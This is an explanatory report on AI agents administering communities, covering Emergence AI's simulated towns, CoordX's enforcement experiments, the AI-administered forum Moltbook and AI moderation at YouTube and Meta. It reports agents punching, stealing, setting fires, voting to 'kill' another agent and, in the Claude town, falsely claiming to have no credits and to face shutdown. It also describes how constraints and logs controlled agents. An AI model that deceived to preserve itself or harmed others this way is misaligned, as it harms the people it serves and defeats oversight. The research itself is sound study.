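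Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone choosing an AI administrator. A trial among well-behaved members is weak evidence of how a model acts under provocation. The radio forum's administrator could treat polite restorers fairly for months and then respond quite differently to a group that spends a week insulting it.

Living alongside other models seemed to have the opposite effect on Grok's agents, which offended in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think a mostly law-abiding population may have restrained them. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Grok played all ten characters in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Those three did not include Anchor, whose profile calls for physical confrontation.

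### A town that nearly always agreed

The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the original five. They had instructions to weigh each proposal critically and not approve everything, but 98% of their votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues classify anything above 85% as rubber-stamping, though they add that so much voting suggests real engagement.

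Near-unanimity may be a weakness because a vote protects a community only if it can stop a bad proposal. Suppose a proposal has a harmful flaw, each of the nine agents other than the proposer has a 30% chance of missing it, and six of the nine must vote in favour for it to pass. The proposal passes about 2.5% of the time if the agents make their mistakes independently, but nearly 30% of the time if all nine are copies of one model and tend to miss the same things. In the second case, a vote of ten agents gives hardly more protection than the judgement of one.

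The Claude town's record doesn't show that this happened, since its proposals may simply have been good. The way the town counted votes probably also exaggerated the agreement, because a proposal passed automatically on its sixth vote in favour. The average proposal received 5.7 votes, so in many cases up to three agents may never have voted, and any objections they had would not appear in the figures.

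According to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report, Emergence AI ran a follow-up experiment with seven towns over 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, the voting process worked as designed, but agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent.

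The Claude town was orderly, but it had 18 confirmed deceptions, more than any of the other four towns. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search 70,489 logged actions from all five towns for deception, then checked the flagged actions against records such as the credit ledger. Typically, an agent in the Claude town told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down when, according to the ledger, it still had some. The total overstates the number of separate lies, because a false plea sent to five agents counted five times. All 29 actions flagged in that town dated from day 10 or later, so a one-week trial would have missed them.

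In the same check, the researchers could confirm only 21 of the language model's 52 flags in the other towns. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about theft and arson that the model had classified as fabrications. An AI administrator that made the same mistake would penalise members for reporting wrongdoing.

### How far to trust the five results

Emergence AI gave the agents the means to commit crimes and, to some extent, encouraged them to. The agents had tools for punching, stealing and arson as well as for hugging and blogging, and Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal ones to create moral dilemmas. The agents' instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore a score called Influence, with a warning that violence was a crime. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime counts therefore measure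 how readily each model broke rules when given the means, and are a poor guide to how often it would do harm in an ordinary community.

Nothing stopped offenders, either. An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, complaints had no effect and no crime led to punishment. Emergence AI did this deliberately to see whether agents would keep rules that nobody enforced. We can learn little from the experiment about communities with working enforcement, which an AI administrator would normally provide.

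Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attributed the crimes to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities, but the logs only partly support this explanation. Grok agents were punching each other within hours, and five of the ten had committed crimes by the end of the first day. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly steady rate from the start. Gradual change better fits Flora, whose fires went from three on day 4 to twelve on day 12, and the late deceptions in the Claude town.

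The two papers differ on how many runs there were. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times, saw the same broad outcome each time and reported one representative run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say Emergence AI ran one world per model, five in all. Either way, the published figures for each town describe a single run, which is weak evidence because chance can make a large difference. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues later ran their own version of the Grok town three times with identical rules and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

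Some of the totals don't match either. Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. These differences are too small to change the contrast between the towns, but they make it unwise to rely on any exact figure.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Even at the time, they were mostly the cheaper versions, which the researchers chose because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. The results therefore don't show which current model would run a community best. The finding most likely to stay relevant is that identically worded rules led to outcomes ranging from order to extinction, depending on the model.

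### Rebuilding the town to test enforcement

Akkil and colleagues argue that telling agents not to do something can fail over a long run, and that software should make the worst actions impossible. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues, of the company CoordX, published a test of that idea. Emergence AI had not answered their request for the town's software by the time they finished, so they rebuilt it from the published instructions, profiles, constitution and logs.

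Their town was smaller, with ten agents, 39 tools and runs of two or three simulated days. Every agent ran on Grok, which the researchers chose as the hardest case. The original Grok model was no longer available, so they used a newer one. From their second study on, they rewarded crime, because it had gained offenders nothing of value in the original town. They raised the reward until trial runs produced at least ten crimes a day. Their crime counts are therefore useful for comparing kinds of enforcement, but they don't measure how often agents would offend on their own.

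The four studies included 79 main runs, and the researchers registered each study's hypotheses in advance. In some conditions, every action by an agent became a signed entry in a record. In the strictest condition, software also checked each entry before the action took effect and refused any that called one of four crime tools (for punching, intimidation, theft and arson).

The first study ran each of seven settings three times. With no enforcement, runs averaged 12.3 crimes. When every action was signed but none was refused, the average was 8.7, but individual runs varied so much that Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw no meaningful difference. A perfect log had little effect because nothing in the town used it. When the software refused to run the tools for committing crimes, there were 87 failed attempts and no crimes. One of those three towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of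 energy.

The researchers also tried allowing a limited number of crimes. They set a cap for each type, using Australian crime rates multiplied by up to 100, and no run exceeded its caps. In one run, however, agents that had used up the allowance for intimidation started punching instead. Similarly, if a forum's founders limited how many members their AI administrator could ban each day, it might mute people or bury their posts instead, unless the limit covered those actions too.

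### Punishment after the fact

The second study compared refusal with punishment. An agent that suffered or saw a crime could report it at the police station, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one condition, reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales solve that type of crime (6.5% to 48.6% of the time, depending on the type). In another, the signed record proved every report that matched a real crime. The table gives totals for five runs of each condition.

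| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, with proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Software refuses the act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There was more crime under both kinds of punishment than with no enforcement. But Anchor, the agent instructed to create conflict, committed most of it. Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 39 to 18 and then to 9, so the prospect of punishment may have deterred them somewhat.

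Few agents went to the police station to report crimes, so punishment had little chance to work. The third study therefore let agents file reports from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Four of the five paired runs had less crime when proof came from the record, and the totals were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses.

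Anchor carried on as before, committing 86% of the crimes and receiving 54 of the 57 punishments. Punished agents typically offended again within one simulated hour. Offenders in this study also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile told it to seek.

Punishment might still deter AI agents if more crimes were reported. By the researchers' rough estimate, an agent gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if the act was reported and proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven, less than the gain. A reporting rate of 38% would have been enough to cancel the gain. However, switching off the effects of Influence in part of the second study made no clear difference to crime, so the agents may not have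 been weighing gains against penalties.

Findings from one character may also not apply to AI agents in general. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested punishment on a single agent whose goal rewarded conflict. In the original mixed town, where Gemini played Anchor, the same profile led to only three offences in 15 days. Both the profile and the model seem to affect how an agent behaves, and the CoordX studies varied neither.

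Still, punishment works only if it changes what an agent does next, while refusing to carry out an action works however the agent responds. That is a good reason to use hard constraints to stop an AI administrator from taking actions that software can recognise and nobody could undo, such as deleting the forum's archive.

Banning tools is less useful for most of what a moderator does. The CoordX software could ban four tools because no honest agent needed them. It could not judge whether a message misled or insulted its reader, and the researchers did not measure such harms. The radio forum's administrator needs the tool that removes posts, and it would use the same tool to remove abuse or a fair complaint about its own decisions. Software can count the removals, but it can't tell which were wrongful without judging what the posts mean.

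### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, one trustworthy program checked every action, kept the only log and assessed every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues admit that with such a host, an ordinary central log would have worked as well as their own system. The fourth study dropped the assumption that the host could be trusted. It divided the ten agents among three organisations, and the one that included Anchor hosted the town.

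In some runs the researchers scripted the host to cheat, so the cheating was not an AI model's decision. The host let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log, and every four hours filed a false report against a random agent of another organisation.

The other arrangement replaced the central host with a shared record, and each organisation checked every action itself. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and an organisation had no say in reports against its own agents. Each arrangement had five runs.

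| Who kept the record | Crimes that took effect | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Agents filed 42 genuine complaints about the cheating host's agents, and the host upheld none of them. Its log showed no offences by its own agents and 55 by agents of the other two organisations, so anyone who read only the log would have mistaken the victims for the culprits. The host also failed to protect some agents on its own side. Anchor, which committed all 71 crimes, directed 39 of them at agents of its own organisation.

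The radio forum's AI administrator is in much the same position as this host. If it followed a mistaken rule that classifies complaints about moderation as abuse, it would produce a similar record without cheating.

The victims kept reporting crimes even though the reports led nowhere, and they did not strike back. The researchers had expected them to do one or the other, giving up on reports or retaliating. Between the first day and the second, complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 to 24, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the town's rules allowed it. Each run lasted only two days, so a slower response had little time to develop. Human members would probably react sooner, and unlike these agents they could leave.

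It is debatable how much of this counts as a discovery. The researchers acknowledge that the crimes and false convictions followed from how they set up the two systems, and they describe those outcomes as checks that the simulation worked. The setup left only the agents' reaction undetermined. Two of the three researchers also designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. They disclose this, and they published their code and every run, so others can more easily look for mistakes.

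The agents had no means of attacking the protocol, and the scripted host cheated only in ways that the shared record could reveal. Each action needed the other organisations' acceptance, so a dishonest organisation could have brought the town to a halt by refusing legitimate actions, but the host in these runs never tried this.

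## What happened on Moltbook, a social network administered by an AI agent?

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. More than 10,000 agents were chatting there within two days, according to The Star (2026), and by 2 February the site's claimed total was 1.5 million. Unlike Emergence AI's simulated towns, Moltbook was open to anyone who had an agent, and its administrator was an agent too.

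### What the administrator controlled

Schlicht installed the administrator on a new Mac mini and named it Clawd Clawderberg after the head of Meta, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. It ran on the personal-agent software OpenClaw. Xu and colleagues found that routine chats can loosen an agent's defaults in that software. The agent built Moltbook from scratch, according to a profile in Fortune (2026). Schlicht told NBC News that he then gave it control of the site, including making announcements, welcoming new agents and moderating the conversation, Euronews (2026) reported.

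The AI administrator's role may have been smaller than "control of the site" suggests. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), a summary of an interview from 2 February, Schlicht had not yet built any moderation for agents that leaked their owners' private data. Software ranked posts by votes. Agents registered with a single automated request, which their owners confirmed by email and with a post on X. Nobody seems to have published a log of the administrator's removals and bans, or described a way to appeal them, so outsiders can't tell how much it moderated or how well. Moltbook's human team could still change the servers and had to do so within days.

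### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found a database key in its public code. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can see, but Moltbook's database had no restrictions. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the key gave access to login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with the database key could also edit any post. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

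Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer through a private message on X at 21:48 UTC. The first fix, at 23:29, closed access to several tables, including one for the site's administrators. An hour later the researchers found that they could still rewrite posts. Moltbook's team blocked that at 00:44 and finished the last repair at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message.

Stopping the problem was quick, but noticing it depended on luck. Two groups of outside researchers found the fault independently, and there is no sign that the administrator noticed it. Some of the damage may also have been permanent. Moltbook reset all the login tokens, but it could not recall any private messages that somebody had already copied.

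The site went offline, and when it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the length of the outage as about 44 hours, although its start and end times are 68 hours apart.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the site's team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had verified owners. It was still running in late 2026, but it is unclear whether Clawd Clawderberg still helped run it.

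### Votes that filtered almost nothing

Moltbook copied Reddit's voting system, in which members vote good posts up and bad ones down. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, most of them from the University of Passau, examined whether this system worked. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days between late January and early March.

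Downvotes made up only 0.6% of the votes on posts, compared with 10% to 20% on Reddit. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues also point out that a post's votes were almost unrelated to its length or whether it had links, but neither is a good measure of quality.

The votes for harmful authors are better evidence. The researchers used software to sort 2.5 million posts and comments by how harmful they were, starting from examples that people had labelled. Ten authors wrote a fifth of everything the software marked as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

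Strings that looked like passwords and access keys also appeared in public posts and comments, and no agent flagged them. None of the keys the team could test still worked. Some were several days old by then, so their owners may have cancelled them.

Tampering may explain part of the voting record, because outsiders could have altered votes as well as posts while the database was open. Wiz published a record of an agent with 502,223 karma (points earned from votes) but only 18 followers. In the Passau data, the five agents with the most karma had written an average of ten posts.

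### Two floods of spam

Four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. That was 32% of the comments Li had collected up to then. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator was running a script through a list of posts.

Their share then fell to 0.5%, but this isn't evidence that the administrator caught them. Li attributes the fall to a "platform intervention" in the abstract but never describes one in the paper, and the accounts' operator may have stopped. The sampling also changed. Li collected all comments up to 5 February, then used a sample that favoured busy posts, whereas the four accounts had mostly targeted posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

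The second flood was larger. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied just over a million posts from Moltbook's first month and found that 57% belonged to "mbc-20", a scheme for creating crypto tokens by posting short lines of code. Agents published 356,389 of these posts on 9 February alone. Every one had the same machine-readable label, so a simple filter could have caught them.

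Moltbook had no rule against crypto promotion until 14 February, when its instructions banned it from the main community. Crypto promotion posted there after that date was a *missed violation*, a post that breaks the rules but that the administrator leaves alone. In the week after 25 February, crypto made up 53% of the posts in that community.

### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

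Member agents took instructions from text files on Moltbook's server. One file, the heartbeat, was a checklist that each agent downloaded at regular intervals and carried out step by step. The others described the site's features and rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and measured activity before and after six changes. The archived copies don't show whether Schlicht or his agent made the changes.

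| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | First-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | "Do NOT post" crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell 83%, but their share only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
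| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with steps for upvoting and replying | Posts fell 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. In their main example, the files had always encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but few did. After the March checklist told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose.

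It rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, though, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. The new checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority, but authors joined their own threads no more often than before. Turning advice into a checklist step made little difference in these figures, but the study had only four days of data after the change, so a larger effect may have come later.

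The evidence on hard constraints has a different weakness, because several of the changes that the team counts as hard constraints were only sentences in a file. The comment limit allowed four accounts a combined 400 comments a day, but the four spam accounts posted more than 118,000 on 5 February, so the software cannot have been enforcing the limit.

Even the 88% drop after the limits on new agents is hard to attribute to those limits. New agents' average number of first-day posts fell from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the supposed maximum of three. Their other actions, mostly comments, fell from an average of 29 to 0.4, although the rule allowed 20 comments. The token flood peaked the next day, and the number of new agents nearly tripled. Many of these new agents may have been accounts that posted token entries and never commented.

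The clearest hard constraints on Moltbook came from the security repairs. A Wiz researcher had edited a live post to prove it was possible. After Moltbook's team blocked outside editing, he could not change the post back, and the team deleted it. Resetting the login tokens also cut off every agent until its owner reconnected it. Both measures worked regardless of the agents' instructions, as did the software in the CoordX town that blocked the tools for crime.

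The maths puzzle was a hard constraint too, and it had an immediate effect: the share of posts stuck in "pending" rose from 29% to 67%. It still did not reduce the share of spam, perhaps because it tested arithmetic, which spammers' agents can do as well as anyone's. (If pending posts stayed hidden as intended, readers saw less of the spam than the figures imply.)

The study gives some support to the more modest claim that agents follow instructions more readily when those instructions are in their context as they act. The March checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts halved. But posting had more than doubled the week before, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. The drop fits Chen's finding that agents followed a rule while it was in their context and often broke it after a summary left it out.

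### Did the agents police one another?

After Moltbook's first weekend, the Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* asked whether the agents could organise against spammers and create a good moderation policy. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found signs of self-regulation in replies to posts containing instructions that other agents might carry out. Feng and colleagues also found signs of it in reactions to the token flood. The Passau team, however, found no enforcement of norms.

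| Study | Data | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments | Warning words in comments, such as "unsafe" | Larger share of warnings under posts with instructions |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments | Posts complaining about token spam | 305 complaints among 886 posts that discussed it |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments | Downvotes, disagreement in replies, and harmful content | Hardly any downvotes or disagreement |

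The first two studies measured whether agents objected, while the Passau team mostly measured whether objections had any effect, so both findings can be true. An agent that complained about token entries filling its feed had noticed a real problem, but its complaint didn't remove any of them. Crime reports in Emergence AI's towns had just as little effect.

There were also few objections compared with the amount of spam. Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints, about one for every 2,000 token posts, although they counted only complaints in communities that were not about tokens. In Manik and Wang's data, most comments were neutral, and endorsements outnumbered warnings.

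Manik and Wang's method was crude, as they partly acknowledge. They counted a post as potentially risky if it contained even one word such as "use", "run" or "should", and they sorted replies by keyword. A reply that agreed with a post about an unsafe practice could therefore count as a warning against the post.

The Passau measure of disagreement probably misses some objections. It detected conflict in only 0.01% of message pairs, but the software that classified them was trained on human debates. It also compared posts with their replies, whereas the complaints that Feng and colleagues counted were separate posts.

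Some of the objections may also not have been spontaneous, since Moltbook's instructions recommended correcting posts that were wrong. Nothing in these studies suggests that, by early March, the agents had created a moderation policy or the administrator had acted on their complaints.

### How much of it was human?

In Moltbook's most famous posts, agents announced that they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and declared humanity obsolete. But people could have written any of these posts, because Wiz found that anyone could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Wiz also found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

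Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded instead that Moltbook had no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. Wiz counted every registration in the database at the end of January, while Zerhoudi's team counted only agents with a linked X account over the following weeks. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description, as one would expect if many of them existed only to register an agent.

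Li tried to separate human from autonomous posting by its timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent will do so at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. None of the six most talked-about themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

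The 54.8% figure is probably too high. If an agent has 50 four-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap from the outage, its average gap is 4.8 hours and the standard deviation is 5.5 hours. Its CoV is therefore 1.16, and it counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but not the gap caused by the outage. The change to half-hourly checks on 5 February would also have made agents that followed the schedule look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents were irregular because they posted in bursts, often less than a second apart, which is a sign of scripts rather than people typing.

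Li used the outage as the main check on the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li interprets as people reconnecting their agents first. But in the same paper, Li reports that agents on a regular schedule resumed before the human operators did, which contradicts that interpretation.

Li also treats a theme's decline after the restart as a sign that people had been promoting it. But the phrase "my human" declined more than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions.

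Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Moltbook was human-directed, but there is good evidence that people could post freely and that some ran many accounts. Even agents that nobody prompted were following a checklist from the site, and many also followed a personality their owner had written. The "self-evolution trilemma" is a mathematical argument about groups of agents that learn only from one another. It cites Moltbook, but Moltbook was never closed to human input.

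### What a network of agents can show about people

In some ways, Moltbook resembled a human forum. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. It found that a small number of agents and posts accounted for much of the activity, and that interest in a post faded with time, as happens on human sites. One difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion.

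These similarities are of little use in predicting how people would respond to an AI administrator. The radio forum's members know each other, return to their own threads and resent unfair treatment. On Moltbook, 91% of authors never commented on their own posts, and only about 3% of the interactions between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Most agents stopped posting within the 40 days that the Passau team studied, probably because their owners lost interest and not because the agents objected to the moderation.

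Moltbook could also rewrite its members' instructions and have thousands of them download the new version within the hour. A forum for people has no such control over its members, who may not even read the rules. Moltbook also had no charter to measure drift against.

Moltbook shows how activity figures can mislead the people in charge of a site. It had the usual signs of a healthy forum, with a million posts in a month and first comments that typically arrived within a minute. But on 9 February, the busiest day in Feng and colleagues' data, 96% of the posts were token spam.

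## What happened when platforms handed the moderation of human members to AI?

YouTube, Meta and Reddit have all let AI make moderation decisions that people used to make about human members. All three still involve humans in moderation, and none has given AI all the powers that the radio forum's administrator holds. Unlike most of Moltbook's agents, people notice when a platform removes their posts, and they appeal, sign petitions and write to newspapers.

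| Platform | What AI could do without prior approval | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, spring 2020 | Remove videos | Writing the rules, reviewing appeals |
| Meta, 2026 | Remove posts, disable accounts | Writing the rules, testing the AI and, according to Meta, the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts |
| Reddit's Rules Hub, 2026 | Whatever each community's moderators switch on | Writing the rules, choosing the AI's powers, reading its logs |

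### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their reviewers home and relied more heavily on software. Many other platforms turned to automation too. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that EFF urged platforms at the time to keep the new systems temporary and transparent, and to make their decisions easy to appeal.

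YouTube's software normally flagged suspect videos, and people decided whether they broke the rules. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos in a normal quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Without that review, a false alarm could get someone's video removed instead of just taking up a reviewer's time.

YouTube chose to let its software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not break the rules. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more violations online. In the table, the removal totals come from Tubefilter (2020) and the appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last three rows are derived from these figures.

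| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Video makers appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they were right twice as often, which the appeal rate alone would not have shown.

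The reinstatements give a minimum for the number of mistakes, because users never appealed about 97% of removals. If half of those were also wrongful, the total would be 5.7 million, which is almost certainly too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true figure could be almost anywhere between 161,000 and a few million.

YouTube had deliberately set the software to remove more, so the software's limitations explain only part of this. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy to catch as many violations as possible, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline, since many reviewers had already gone home in March.

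To limit the damage, YouTube usually issued no strike when software removed a video without human review. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. The number of channels removed stayed at roughly 2 million a quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. The blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) cites a Financial Times report that the machines had over-censored borderline videos. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". According to YouGov, he also said they lacked people's grasp of cultural context and nuance.

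YouTube could count its mistakes only because something other than the original software reviewed the appeals. It put extra resources into those reviews, which presumably meant people. If the same software had reviewed the appeals, many of the 161,000 videos might have stayed down, and the success rate of appeals might have looked normal. An AI-run community without humans could make as many mistakes as YouTube did and have no comparable count of them.

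The episode is much less informative about drift. People still wrote YouTube's rules, and most of the reviewers were away for only a few months. YouTube says the reviewers' decisions also train its software, but the effects of losing that feedback may not have had time to show. Facebook's figures are even less useful. TheWrap mentions that Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for breaking its rules, but that count doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

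### Meta's switch to language models

Most moderation software in 2020 sorted posts by patterns learned from labelled examples, and it often misclassified satire or new slang. A language model can apply a written rule to a post in context, so the results from 2020 are a poor guide to how accurate AI moderation is now.

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies whose staff review content. Each system would take over only after it had consistently outperformed Meta's existing methods. The written rules would stay the same, and people would still make the most serious decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

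Meta reported that in early tests, one AI system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In 2020, YouTube had to choose between missed violations and wrongful removals. A stricter filter misses fewer violations but wrongly removes more content, so a system that reduces both errors must be better at distinguishing violations from permitted content.

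Meta had already replaced more human review than its announcement suggested. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives similar figures but says that Meta reached the halfway point in 2025, before the announcement. Some later accounts overstate the Financial Times report by leaving out the limit to certain types of content and describing a plan to automate 90% of all moderation.

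Requests for human review are presumably cases that Meta's older software would have passed to a person. If so, the language models are taking over the review of doubtful cases, which YouTube skipped in 2020. The Financial Times' sources said Meta's main motive was to save billions of dollars, which Meta denies.

Meta's AI moderation could drift for two reasons. Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for one model may not hold for its replacement. In Emergence AI's towns, the same rules led to very different outcomes depending on the model. Meta also trained its systems partly on past decisions by human reviewers, and as people review less, there are fewer new decisions to train on.

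### Banned accounts and failed appeals

One night in March 2026, Camille Hanson woke to a notice that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. The New York Times reported her case in July, in a story that The Star republished as *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts* (2026).

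The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts. According to ifeng's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, Meta found that it had banned two of them by mistake, including the Hansons'. Hackers had taken over another two and used them to break child-safety rules, so Meta considered those bans correct but returned the accounts to their owners. It upheld the fifth ban.

One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Athenia Rodney, who runs it, lost six accounts in 2025 over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, so it already had evidence that somebody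 else was using her account.

Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got his account back but soon lost it again over an alleged copyright violation, which he denies. Meta restored it a second time after the newspaper asked.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older AI tools had banned all five accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). That is a fair point, since mistakes by the old tools are not evidence against the new ones. Five accounts chosen by a newspaper also can't establish an error rate. Meta also says that one of its newer systems stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A system like that might have helped Rodney.

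But AI can also make account takeovers easier. Meta's support chatbot can reset passwords, and in May 2026 hackers exploited a weakness in it to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. If hackers post forbidden material from a stolen account, a second automated system may ban the owner.

Roberts' reply also does not explain why the appeals failed. If a person decided the Hansons' appeal, they upheld a ban that Meta later called a mistake. If no person did, Meta was not doing what it had promised that same month, although the appeal may have come slightly before the announcement. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* also contrasts Meta's promise with what users describe.

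Many users believe that no human looks at their appeals, and more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for human review. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions independently, received over 750 public comments on a case about disabled accounts. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that many commenters said decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. These are users' impressions, and a hurried human reviewer could send the same curt rejection.

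The case began when Meta missed violations by an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who raised the matter internally twice. The first time, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. The second time, it recognised the threats and permanently disabled the account. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the delay.

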